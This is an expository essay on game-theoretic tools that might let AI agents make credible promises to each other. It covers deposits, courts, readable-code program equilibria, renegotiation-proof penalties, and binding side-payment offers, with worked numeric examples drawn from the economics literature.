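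They also tested contracts that don't leave the decision to the payer. In one type, the agents agree on a structured record of who will pay for which square, and a program moves the chips. An agent that doesn't have the chips it owes gets a score of 0 immediately, a penalty that few real payment systems could impose. In another type, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a separate language model decides at each turn whether the agreement covers the move. This lets the agents make agreements that are hard to put into code, but the outcome depends on how the model interprets them. In a third type, the program deducts the payment from the payer's final score. This would also suit A if it started with no money, because the 2.5 could come out of the 6 it receives when B shares.

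Relying on courts ties up no money in advance, but courts are slow and uncertain. Suppose B goes to court whenever A doesn't pay, and the court makes A pay half the time. B can then expect only 1.25 from a promised bonus of 2.5, which is too little. A could promise 5 to raise B's expected payment to 2.5, but this works only if going to court costs B almost nothing. For the small sums that software agents are likely to exchange, a lawsuit would usually cost more than the bonus.

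An unreliable court can still strengthen a relational contract. If there is a 50% chance that a court orders payment, A expects 4.75 rather than 6 from keeping a bonus of 2.5, and the δ above which A prefers to pay falls from 0.625 to about 0.45. A platform where both agents have accounts can do better than a court, since it can take the money from A's balance or exclude A from future business. It can also step in only when one of the agents complains, rather than handling every payment.

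### What is different about AI agents

A person who breaks a promise usually faces consequences. Wyse and colleagues argue that promises between AI agents may be "cheap talk" (non-binding statements that don't directly affect anyone's payoff), because someone can start or end an agent at will. Such an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation requires.

In the relational contract, suppose A values the next game at 90% of this one but has only a 60% chance of still running by then. If A's reputation ends when A does, δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and A can't credibly promise 2.5. Attaching the reputation to A's owner would make a replacement agent inherit A's record, unless the owner can register again under a new name. To deter that, a new identity would have to cost more than the bonus the owner saved by breaking its promise, or other agents would have to treat every newcomer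 with suspicion.

Copying an agent can leave its deposit too small to back its promises. An owner can run ten copies of A, each of which promises 2.5 to a different partner, with the same deposit of 3 behind all of them. If all ten withhold payment at once, the owner saves 25 and loses 3. Whoever holds the deposit therefore needs to know how many promises it is backing at once, and may have to refuse new ones.

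Even if A is honest, its owner may be able to change its instructions, shut it down or empty its account after B has shared and before A has paid. B should therefore consider what A's owner can do, as well as how A tends to behave.

Asking A to be honest on its own account raises another difficulty. According to Wyse and colleagues, an agent that acts for somebody must put that person's interests first. If A takes this literally in a one-off game, it should keep the 2.5. Nobody will share with agents that behave this way, so their owner can gain by putting the bonus where neither it nor its agent can reach it.

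### Can readable source code make a promise binding?

A program can make a more credible promise than a person can, because its text determines what it does and another program can read that text. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows that programs that read each other's text can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and the program chooses that player's move. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. In a single round of the repeated example, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 7. If B submits a program with different text, A's program defects and B gets at most 3. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so they can sustain cooperation without a bonus or a second round.

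The agents could use the same trick to secure A's bonus. Since a program can check which player it is acting for, one text can contain instructions for both. Suppose both agents submit a program that has A continue, B share and A pay 2.5 if the texts match. If the texts differ, the program has A stop, and has B take if it gets the move. If A deletes the instruction to pay, it gets at most 2 instead of 3.5. If B changes the text, A stops and B gets 2 instead of 7.5.

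Tennenholtz proves that, for any number of players, programs of this kind can produce in a single game essentially the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows in repeated games. The result doesn't determine which programs A and B will submit, so they still have to agree on the size of the bonus.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each party commits to honour the agreement if the other does. The paper also gives an example in which such commitments can hurt buyers. If competing sellers all promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price can become the best choice for every seller.

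One objection to the claim that readable code is itself a commitment is that the commitment also depends heavily on the shared computer, which runs exactly the text that the other player's program has read and lets nobody change it in between. Without that computer, A's owner could show B one program and run another, or replace the program after B has shared. Tennenholtz also remarks that the computer need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions. A's program might correctly decide to pay 2.5 while the bank that holds A's money does nothing. Tennenholtz accepts that one may view the computer as a mediator, although it does less than most mediators because the programs reason about each other themselves.

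Exact matching is also brittle. If B's developer adds a single space to the text, both programs defect, even though the logic of B's program hasn't changed. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. Two firms that write their agents separately would almost never produce the same text, though they might both adopt a published template.

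Oesterheld's alternative is for each program to run the other and respond to what it does. If both programs always did this, A's would simulate B's, which would simulate A's, and neither would finish. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates without running a simulation in a small fraction of cases, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move, much like tit for tat, the strategy of repeating the other player's last move. Two such programs always cooperate, and the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. A program that always defects gets 10 in 5% of cases and 3 in the rest, for an average of 3.35, much less than the 7 it would get by cooperating.

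Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that programs that simulate their opponents respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. But Oesterheld's version doesn't generally work with three or more players, and with two it supports only a limited range of outcomes. Cooper and colleagues extend it to many more cases and prove a folk theorem for programs that share a source of randomness. Without shared randomness, simulation can't produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

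Simulation also takes time, which Tennenholtz's model leaves out. His programs contain no loops, so they always finish. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows more general programs and reduces the players' payoffs according to how long the computation takes. A player then has to weigh what it can learn about its partner against the payoff it loses by computing for longer.

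The hardest case is probably an agent built on a language model. Its behaviour depends on its instructions, often on chance, and on billions of parameters that B can read but not interpret. Exact matching helps little when two owners have given their agents different private instructions. Simulation would require A's owner to hand over the model and those instructions, which might include the most that A is willing to pay. Earlier work on program equilibrium had neglected private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* addresses it by letting agents disclose what they know only on certain conditions.

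Owners can avoid some of these difficulties by making only the promise readable. A could let a short program hold the 2.5 and pay it to B if B shares, and B could check that program without understanding the model behind A. The program acts as escrow, so B must still make sure that A's owner can't alter it and that it will correctly detect that B has shared.

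## Does the bonus still deter if the agents can renegotiate?

A last-round bonus that any earlier defection cancels can sustain cooperation in all fifteen rounds, but only if a cancelled bonus stays cancelled. If A defects in round 14 and B then agrees to restore the bonuses, A gets 17 points over the last two rounds instead of 14. B has a reason to agree, because refusing would leave B 4 points worse off in round 15 and wouldn't recover what it lost in round 14.

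B can reason the same way as A, so both defect in round 14 and sign a new agreement for round 15. Cooperation then breaks down in the earlier rounds too, working backward from round 14. Each agent ends with 49, the same as if the bonus had ignored earlier defections.

The same thing can happen without payments. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) describes a game that two players play twice. If both cooperate in the first round, each gets 4, but a player who defects gets 5. In the second round, the players can settle on a good equilibrium that gives each of them 3 or a bad one that gives each of them 1. Suppose they agree to choose the bad one only after a defection. A defector then gets 5 + 1 = 6, less than the 4 + 3 = 7 from cooperating, so both cooperate. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the good equilibrium even after a defection. A defector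 then gets 5 + 3 = 8, more than the 7 from cooperating, so cooperation in the first round is no longer an equilibrium.

### Who gains from the new bargain

The agents don't have to split the gains from a new agreement equally. With side payments, they can divide the 14 points from round 15 in any way that gives each at least the 3 it would get without an agreement. A already has 10 points from round 14 and would have had 14 over the two rounds by cooperating, so the threat deters A only if the new agreement gives it less than 4. The agreement raises the agents' combined points for round 15 from 6 to 14, and A must receive less than an eighth of that gain.

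This could happen if B can make a final offer that A must accept or reject. B might offer to restore the bonuses if A first pays it 3.9. A would accept, because it would get 3.1 instead of 3, but it would end with only 13.1 over the two rounds. If A makes the final offer instead, it can demand 3.9 from B and end with 20.9. B's owner could also instruct it never to accept less than 10.5 after a betrayal. If A knows about this instruction and believes B will follow it, A expects at most 13.5 from defecting and has no reason to try.

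Negotiating also has a cost in money, time and emotions, which Parilina and colleagues give as a reason for signing one long contract. With an equal split, each agent gains 4 from the new agreement, so a negotiating cost of more than 4 each would prevent it. But two programs that can exchange a standard contract in seconds will rarely face a cost that high.

### Penalties that move money and penalties that destroy value

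The agents can solve the problem by replacing the cancelled bonus with a fine. Suppose their agreement keeps the bonuses for round 15 in force after A defects in round 14, but requires A to pay B 3.5. A ends with 10 − 3.5 + 7 = 13.5, less than the 14 it would get by cooperating in both rounds. A would like to cancel the fine, but B would lose every point that A saved. The agents will already earn the full 14 between them in round 15, so changing the agreement would create no further gain to share.

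Bonuses in every round also make a lone defector lose immediately, because it must pay its victim, and the victim has no reason to give the money back.

This suggests that renegotiation generally undermines penalties that destroy value for the two agents together, but not penalties that only move value from one to the other. Suppose each agent leaves a deposit of 3.5 with a mediator, and A defects in round 15. If neither agent would otherwise receive A's deposit, they can ask the mediator to release it and then split it evenly. A then loses only 1.75, less than the 3 it gained by defecting. If the deposit goes to B, B will refuse to share it, and A will lose the full 3.5.

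Cartels also seem to choose penalties that their members won't be tempted to waive. *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2013) describes how some cartels require a member that breaks the agreement to buy a certain quantity from a competitor or hand over a valuable customer. The competitor gains from this compensation, so it isn't tempted to overlook the violation, as members would be if the punishment were a price war that hurt everyone in the cartel.

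The rule needs a qualification: if agents can't pay each other when they renegotiate, a wasteful penalty can survive as long as dropping it wouldn't benefit the punisher. In another of Ray's examples, a lender chooses which of two projects a borrower may invest in. The lender earns the same interest from both, but the borrower earns more from one of them. The lender can therefore threaten to impose the worse project after a default, which supports larger loans. If the borrower could pay a small fee to keep the better project, the threat would be weaker.

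Ray's lender and borrower also have a known last period. The longer they have left, the larger the loan the threat can support, until the loan becomes too large for the worse project. Only the better project then remains, so in the period before, the lender has nothing to threaten with and the loan has to fall back to its original size. In a long enough game, the loan repeatedly grows and falls back.

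### What counts as renegotiation-proof

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, question whether players who believe they can sustain cooperation would give it up forever because one of them cheated once. They assume that past behaviour can determine which player does better from then on, since ignoring the past entirely would rule out every threat. But they also assume that it can't make both players accept a future that is worse for each of them.

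Their model has two players, no last round and perfect observation of what each player does. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is never a point at which both players would rather switch to the play it prescribes at some other point. Grim trigger fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma because after a defection it gives each player 3 per round, and both would rather return to the cooperation it prescribes at the start, which gives them 7 each.

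A different punishment survives renegotiation. After A defects, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. B gets 10 in the punishment round, so it doesn't want to skip it. A gets 0, but if it refuses, it gets 3 and faces the punishment in the next round instead. If A values the next round at δ times this one, it accepts the punishment when 7δ is at least 3. The same condition makes the original defection unprofitable, since A gains 3 by defecting and loses 7 in the next round. Cooperation therefore requires δ of at least 3/7, as it does with grim trigger.

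Side payments let A pay B to skip the punishment. Skipping it would raise the agents' joint payoff in that round from 10 to 14, so they could agree on any payment between 3 and 7. If A pays only slightly more than 3, the payment barely outweighs the 3 that A gained by defecting, and even slight impatience makes defection worthwhile. With a punishment of two rounds, B would want at least 3 for each, or 6 in total, and the payment would then work as a fine for defecting.

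An agreement to defect in every round passes the weak test, because it contains no better future for the players to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stronger test, under which no future in the agreement may be worse for both players than a future under any other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium that passes this test. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes finding a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation as a longstanding challenge. Rival definitions differ over which alternatives the players could credibly switch to.

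Renegotiation has more effect in Farrell and Maskin's models of competing firms than in the prisoner's dilemma. Without renegotiation, two patient firms can divide the monopoly profit in almost any proportion. When the firms choose quantities, the weak test requires each to receive more than one-ninth. When they choose prices, each needs almost a third, and no equilibrium passes the strong test if the firms are very patient. A firm with a tiny share is hard to punish because the punishment must leave it with even less while keeping its rival at least as well off as before.

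Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that, if players are patient, almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions for passing this test and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The one-round punishment above doesn't depend on that proof.

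For a game with a known end, Ray applies the test backward from the last round. He keeps the last-round equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, finds what these can support in the round before, and repeats the process. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) shows that as such games get longer, the surviving payoffs approach either a single point or part of the efficient frontier. In the repeated example without payments, the only surviving payoffs are 3 each per round, because that game has no other equilibrium.

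### Fines that nobody enforces

Players in a game without a known end can also use fines that no outsider enforces. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) studies two players who can pay each other in every round. It proves that an equilibrium passing the strong test exists if the players are patient and wealthy enough. As the players become more patient, the payoffs in all such equilibria become nearly efficient. The players can divide the gains in almost any way that leaves each better off than it could guarantee alone, so the theory doesn't determine who gets what.

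The proof assumes that the players have a lot of wealth. In the repeated example with no known end, each player would need more than 21 points of its own in every round, which is over three times what it earns by cooperating. That much is enough for the proof, but smaller amounts might also work.

Fines alone can't support cooperation here because a player can refuse to pay them. If B kept cooperating whatever happened, A could defect in every round, ignore every fine and get 10 each time. To prevent this, cooperation would have to bring A at least 10 a round, and likewise for B, but together they earn only 14. The players must therefore threaten to stop cooperating, at least briefly, even though stopping wastes value. In Baliga and Evans's equilibrium, the offender goes through one bad round, pays a fine, and then returns to cooperation on terms that give nearly all the gains to the other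 player. The other player does at least as well as under any alternative that passes the weak test, so it has no reason to renegotiate.

Goldlücke and Kranz split each round into a payment stage and a move stage, and allow any level of patience. Renegotiation does no harm if the players can do it only before making payments. A defector pays its fine and cooperation resumes at once, so both players already expect the best joint result. Renegotiation becomes a problem if they can also do it after someone refuses to pay and before the punishment.

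Their conditions imply that even this makes no difference in the repeated example without a known end, where δ must still be at least 3/7. But the players would have to be more patient if the victim of a lone defector lost 4 instead of getting 0. The players could then punish a refusal to pay with one round of mutual defection, followed by fines that give the punisher all the gains from cooperation. The punisher would give up 4 in the first round and gain an extra 4 in every later one, so it would prefer this to immediate forgiveness only if δ is at least 1/2.

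Destroying money can sometimes help less patient players sustain cooperation. In one of Goldlücke and Kranz's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and δ is 0.3. Cooperation on fixed terms fails the weak test because forgiving a defector is too attractive, but it passes if each player destroys 5/12 of a point in every round. Cooperation is then worth less, so the punisher has less to gain by ending the punishment early.

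These results depend on there being future rounds. After round 15 in the original game, a player that refuses to pay a fine loses nothing, so someone else must enforce it.

### Can an unchangeable program prevent renegotiation?

Two agents can often agree to change a payment held in escrow, even though neither can change it alone. An escrow holder that follows their joint instructions will restore a cancelled bonus if both ask. A program that nobody can alter seems safer, because it will keep the bonus cancelled even if both agents want it back.

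However, the agents can write a second contract. After A defects in round 14, the program cancels the original bonuses, and the agents submit a new program under which each owes the other 3.5 for cooperating in round 15. The original program has carried out its terms, but A still ends with 17. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) notes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with enforcement by the parties themselves. Here, the program enforces the cancellation, but only the agents can decide not to replace the bonuses.

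A second contract can also control what the agents tell the original program. Suppose the program will destroy A's deposit of 3.5 if B reports a defection in round 15. A can offer B a payment of 1 to report that A cooperated. B gains 1, A gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 7, and the program returns the deposit. If the program could detect the defection itself and destroy the deposit immediately, the agents would have nothing to bargain over, but they also couldn't recover the money if the program made a mistake.

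Asking for forgiveness can be risky if the original agreement stays in force. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by Asheim in which either player can insist on returning to the original agreement at any time. Suppose A defects, and the players agree to skip A's punishment. B can pretend to accept this, defect against A, and then insist on the original agreement. Because both players departed from the agreed punishment at the same time, neither is punished under the original agreement. If A expects this, it has little reason to ask for forgiveness.

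A platform could also make new contracts take effect one round after the agents sign them. If A defected in round 14, the new bonuses would come too late and A would get 10 + 3 = 13, less than 14. If A defected in round 13, it would get 10 + 3 + 7 = 20, less than 21. But the delay works only if the agents can't sign the second contract somewhere else.

### Penalties paid to a third party

A penalty paid to an outsider, C, would also make it harder for A and B to renegotiate. If A owes C 4 points for defecting in round 15, A ends with 6 instead of 7. A and B would both like to keep the 4 points between them, but if C has a right to those points, they can't cancel the penalty without C's consent.

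A and B may be able to hide the defection, though. If C relies on B to report defections, A can offer B half of the penalty to stay silent. A then ends with 10 − 2 = 8, and B gets 2 instead of nothing. If A and B always split the saved penalty equally, the penalty must be more than 6 to outweigh the 3 that A gains by defecting.

C might also collude with A. C receives 4 only if A defects, so it could secretly promise to refund A 2 for defecting. A would then get 8, C would get 2, and B would get nothing. Similarly, Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit more than two players, because some players could renegotiate at the others' expense. Baliga and Evans also limit their results to two players.

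Paying the penalty to B avoids this problem, as long as B doesn't receive too much. If A owed B 8 for defecting, B would get 8 if A defected but only 7 if both cooperated. B would then have a reason to provoke a defection or falsely claim that one had happened. In the repeated example, the payment should therefore be more than 3, to deter the defector, and less than 7, to keep the victim from profiting.

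### Useful revisions and demands for more

Preventing every change to a contract would also prevent some useful ones. In the two-move example, suppose A has promised B a binding bonus of 2.5 and has already continued. B's costs then rise unexpectedly, so sharing brings B only 3 instead of 5 before the bonus. B would now get 5.5 by sharing and 7 by taking, so B takes, and A gets 0. If they raise the bonus to 4.5, B shares and gets 7.5, and A gets 1.5, which is better for both.

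One way to distinguish such a revision from harmful renegotiation is to ask whether the agents would have included it in the original contract. They could sensibly have agreed to raise the bonus if B's costs rose, but not to restore it after every defection, because that would have removed the reason to cooperate. If B's costs depend on something public, such as the price of computing time, the original contract can adjust the bonus automatically. Otherwise, A has to decide whether to believe B's claim that its costs have risen.

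B might also demand a larger bonus when nothing has changed. Suppose A has continued and B threatens to take unless A raises the bonus from 2.5 to 5. B would lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat, because sharing already brings it 7.5. A can therefore refuse if it expects B to act in its own interest. But if they hadn't agreed on a bonus before A continued, B could demand almost 6, since A would otherwise get 0. Before continuing, A wouldn't have paid more than 4. A should therefore secure the terms before making a move it can't undo.

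Tests of renegotiation-proofness can miss this danger because they check whether both players would prefer a different future. In *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2022) argue that even efficient, renegotiation-proof equilibria can fail to reflect plausible concerns about how a player's actions today affect their bargaining position later. They propose a model in which the players repeatedly negotiate how to continue.

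The design of the bonus also affects how vulnerable the agents are to such demands. Suppose that, with a bonus only in round 15 and no way to restore it, A threatens to defect in round 14 unless B pays it 2. If A defected, it would lose only 1 (13 instead of 14), but B would lose 11 (3 instead of 14). B would gain by paying if it thought the chance that A would otherwise defect was more than 2/11, or about 18%. With a bonus of 6 in every round, A would lose 3 by defecting once and B would lose only 1, so B would have much less reason to pay.

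## If every agent can make binding offers, do they reach the best joint outcome?

Each bonus in the examples so far was chosen to be large enough to prevent a defection and to leave both agents better off. In practice, each agent or its owner will design offers to serve its own interests. Suppose that everyone knows the payoffs, every promised payment arrives and nobody can renegotiate. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain at no cost should reach an efficient agreement. His argument suggests that the agents will reach the efficient outcome, meaning the one with the largest total payoff, and divide the gains between them.

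Jackson and Wilkie, in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005), found that players often fail to reach the best joint outcome even when all of them can make binding offers. In the first stage of their game, the players simultaneously announce public, binding offers of what they will pay each other for each combination of moves. In the second stage, they choose their moves, and each player receives its payoff from the game plus the payments it is owed, minus the payments it owes.

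An offer can depend on either agent's action or on both. A can promise B 5 points if B cooperates, or only if B cooperates while A defects. A can also promise B 5 points if A defects, which works like posting a bond. B can't refuse an offer, but it can cancel one by promising the same amount back.

### Why an agent might prefer to defect and pay

Suppose the repeated example is played for a single round, a lone defector gets 11 instead of 10, and each agent offers the other 4.5 for cooperating. A lone defector would then net 11 − 4.5 = 6.5, less than the 7 from mutual cooperation, so both cooperate and the offers cancel out.

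But A can do better by changing its offer. It promises to return B's 4.5 if A cooperates, which cancels B's offer, and it promises B 3.1 if B cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3.9 to A, 10.1 to B | 0 to A, 11 to B |
| **A defects** | 7.9 to A, 3.1 to B | 3 to A, 3 to B |

A now does better by defecting whatever B does. B expects this and cooperates, because it then gets 3.1 rather than the 3 it would get by defecting. A's payoff rises from 7 to 7.9, but B's falls from 7 to 3.1, and the total falls from 14 to 11.

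A gains because an agent that expects its partner to defect will cooperate for a small payment. B would get only 3 by defecting too, so A needs to pay only slightly more than 3. If A also wanted to cooperate, it would have to compensate B for the 4 that B could gain by defecting alone.

B can make the same offer. If both agents offer 3.1 for the other's cooperation, each wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the agents have to settle which of them gets 7.9 and which gets 3.1.

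### What each agent could get by making offers alone

Jackson and Wilkie's test for two-player games uses what they call a solo payoff, the most a player could secure if it were the only one allowed to make offers. If its offers leave several equilibria, the calculation assumes the one that is worst for it. Jackson and Wilkie prove that offers that aren't chosen at random can lead to an outcome only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. Otherwise, a player could cancel its partner's offers and make its best solo offer instead, as A did above.

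In a prisoner's dilemma where both agents face the same payoffs, an agent's solo payoff is what it gets by defecting alone, minus the payment needed for its partner to cooperate. That payment is the difference between what the partner gets from mutual defection and what it gets from cooperating alone. If a lone defector gets 11, a lone cooperator gets 0, and mutual defection gives each agent 3, the payment is 3 and the solo payoff is 8. Two solo payoffs add up to 16, but the agents can earn at most 14 together, so no division of the total can give both of them at least their solo payoff.

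The same calculation gives the following results for the repeated example and for two prisoner's dilemmas in Jackson and Wilkie's paper:

| | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Victim | Both defect | Solo payoff | Can offers support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated example, one round | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Yes, just |
| The same with a higher temptation | 7 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 8 | No |
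| Jackson and Wilkie's public-goods game | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Their modified game | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes, just |

The repeated example is therefore at the limit, and definite offers could not support cooperation if the temptation were any larger. In the public-goods game, Jackson and Wilkie find that the only equilibria are inefficient and that players choose their offers at random.

Meeting the solo payoffs is necessary but not always sufficient, because cooperation may depend on promises that can change what a player could gain by revising its own offers. In the repeated example, a lone defector must owe its victim at least 3. A's solo payoff is still 7 when recalculated with B's promise in place, so cooperation passes the full test.

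Cooperation can become easier to support when defection hurts the victim more. If the victim lost 2 points instead of getting 0, a defector would have to pay its partner 5 to cooperate. With a temptation payoff of 11, the solo payoff would then fall to 6, so the agents could agree on 7 each.

### Offers can also destroy an efficient equilibrium

Sometimes the players would have reached the efficient outcome without any offers. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If A swerves and B goes straight, A gets 1 and B gets 2, and their total of 3 is the largest available. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and loses 10 if neither does.

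A can promise to pay B 20 if A swerves while B goes straight. A would then lose 19 by swerving when B goes straight, but only 10 by crashing. Going straight becomes A's best choice whatever B does, so B swerves. A gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but their total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

In other games, binding offers help players reach the best joint outcome. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y and 0 if their choices differ. Without offers, they could both keep choosing Y, because a player who switched alone would get 0. Jackson and Wilkie show that only the better equilibrium remains once the players can make offers, because either player could pay the other to switch to X.

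Problems are also easier when only one side's action affects the other. In Coase's example of a steel mill whose pollution affects a laundry, Jackson and Wilkie find that offers can support the efficient outcome. Offers also work in the two-move example. B can promise to pay A 2.5 if B takes, which has the same effect as the deposit B could forfeit. They end with 6 and 5, and neither could gain by making different offers.

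In Jackson and Wilkie's models, two competing firms can use offers to support the monopoly outcome if they set prices, but not if they choose quantities. Suppose the market price is 10 minus the firms' combined output and production costs nothing. The monopoly profit is then 25, but each firm could secure at least 20 if it were the only one making offers, and no split of 25 gives both firms that much. Customers benefit when the firms fail to reach the monopoly outcome.

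### Why a third player helps

Jackson and Wilkie's theorem is much more favourable with three or more players. Offers can then support any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each agent 7, while mutual defection gives each 3.

The main difference with a third agent is that promises become harder to cancel. Suppose A promises to pay B 20 if A makes a certain move. B can cancel that promise by returning the 20. But if A also promises C 20 for the same move, B would have to give A 40 to cancel both promises, while receiving only 20.

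A third player can help even if it has no move in the game and nothing at stake. Suppose the temptation payoff is 11, and A and B each promise to pay the other 4.5 if they alone defect. C promises A and B 1.2 each if both defect. An agent whose partner defects can now get 4.2 by defecting too, so buying its cooperation costs 4.2 instead of 3. A would get at most 11 − 4.2 = 6.8 by defecting and paying B to cooperate, which is less than the 7 it gets when both cooperate. Both agents therefore cooperate, and C never has to pay. However, C gets 0 whether or not it makes the promise, so someone may have to give it an incentive to take part.

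Jackson and Wilkie point out that a third player can also be seen as holding deposits in escrow. But the advantage depends on the players acting separately. If B and C can plan their offers together, they can return whatever A promises them, and the two-player problem comes back.

### Restricting or replacing the agents' offers

One solution is to limit what the agents may offer. In Varian's 1994 compensation mechanism, players first offer to pay each other for their actions, then play. Jackson and Wilkie explain that this and related schemes achieve efficiency by allowing only payments in proportion to what the other player does. In the example above, A could no longer return B's payment for A's own cooperation. Each agent would try to reduce its payment, but only to 4, the smallest amount that deters defection, and both could still cooperate.

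Somebody has to enforce the limit, and a small change in wording can get around it. In a fundraising campaign, "I will match what others give" stays within the limit. "I will match all contributions" breaks it, because it also covers the speaker's own contribution. Jackson and Wilkie show that a player may gain from making such an offer.

The agents could instead sign a joint contract that makes further offers pointless. Jackson and Wilkie suggest dividing the total evenly after every combination of moves. With a temptation payoff of 11, each agent would get 7 if both cooperated, 5.5 if one defected and 3 if both defected. Each would then want the largest total, and neither could get more than 7 by adding offers. But both agents must sign before either makes a separate offer, and they must be able to verify what each earned, which is difficult if payoffs are hidden. An agent might also refuse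 to sign if it expects to do better by making separate offers.

An outsider can also help by promising payments. In k-implementation, a method due to Monderer and Tennenholtz, the promised payments make the desired move each player's best choice whatever the others do. Geffner and colleagues explain that if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, the outsider can limit its promises to outcomes that won't occur. In the game with choices X and Y, it could promise 1.1 to any player that chooses X while the other chooses Y. Choosing X would then always be best, so the outsider would never have to pay, but it would need enough money for the players to believe its promise.

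This is more expensive in a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium without payments. With a temptation payoff of 11, the outsider would have to pay each agent at least 4 when both cooperate. Those 8 points equal the agents' entire joint gain from cooperating instead of defecting, and the arrangement isn't budget-balanced.

Alternating the offers might also help. Jackson and Wilkie argue that timing makes little difference as long as each player can respond to the other's offers, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers preserve a certain type of efficient equilibrium better than simultaneous ones. That result only covers outcomes that were already equilibria before anyone made an offer, so it doesn't settle whether alternating offers would produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

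### Making promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues let the players build up their promises in stages. In each stage, every player can promise to pay another player or to destroy some of its own payoff, up to a fixed cap for each combination of moves. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to hold another stage. If anyone votes no, the players play the game with all the promises made so far.

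With a temptation payoff of 11 and a cap of 1, each agent could promise at each stage to destroy 1 more of its own points if it defects while the other cooperates. After five stages, a lone defector would get 11 − 5 = 6, less than the 7 from mutual cooperation. The agents then stop adding promises and cooperate, so they never have to destroy any points.

Suppose A uses one stage to offer B 1 point for cooperating while A defects. B votes to stop, and both agents defect. B would get only 1 by cooperating with a defector, so A's offer doesn't change B's choice. A ends with 3 instead of 7. If the cap were 4, A could offer 3.1 in a single stage, and B would no longer want to carry out its threat to defect.

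Small steps can also change how the players divide the gains. In another of Geffner and colleagues' examples, two players can stay at an outcome worth 0 to each or move together to one worth 10 to player 1 and −3 to player 2. If only one of them moves, both lose 2. With a single round of offers, player 1 might pay only 1, because player 2 would then be willing to move if it expected player 1 to move. Player 2 would end with −2, which is worse than having no offers. With a cap of 1, player 1 can add 1 to its promise in each of six stages, so that player 1 ends with 4 and player 2 with 3. If player 1 stops early, both go back to the outcome worth 0.

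Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, their protocol can produce any division of the largest total that leaves every player better off than in a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The proof doesn't settle which division the players should choose, so Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gains. The protocol also needs someone to enforce the cap, since an agent could get around it by making a large promise elsewhere.

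Geffner and colleagues compare their protocol with a simpler one in which the players make all their offers and then vote on whether to keep them, with a single objection cancelling every offer. They consider this unrealistic because it lets players cancel other people's binding contracts. For software agents, the vote may be easier to arrange than many small stages. A program could treat every offer as a draft until all the agents have accepted the whole set, provided that the agents can't make binding offers anywhere else.

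### Letting one agent commit first

If only one agent can make commitments, its offers can't conflict with anyone else's. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader that commits both to its own move and to payments for the others. The leader can also commit to choosing its move at random with stated probabilities.

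Having both kinds of commitment can be worth more than having either alone. In one of their games, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left, Middle or Right:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1 to leader, 0 to follower | −1 to leader, −2 to follower | −1 to leader, 0 to follower |
| **Bottom** | 2 to leader, 0 to follower | 0 to leader, 2 to follower | 0 to leader, 1 to follower |

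Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader commits to playing Top at random a third of the time and to paying the follower 1 whenever the result is Bottom and Left. On average, the follower then gets 2/3 from any of its three choices, and the leader gets 1/3 if the follower chooses Left. The leader needs both commitments because randomizing makes Middle less attractive and the payment makes Left as attractive as Right.

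However, the leader chooses the outcome that is best for itself, which may not have the largest total payoff. If the temptation payoff were 11, the leader would commit to defecting and pay its partner slightly more than 3 to cooperate. The leader would end up with almost 8, but the agents' combined payoff would still be 3 points below the maximum.

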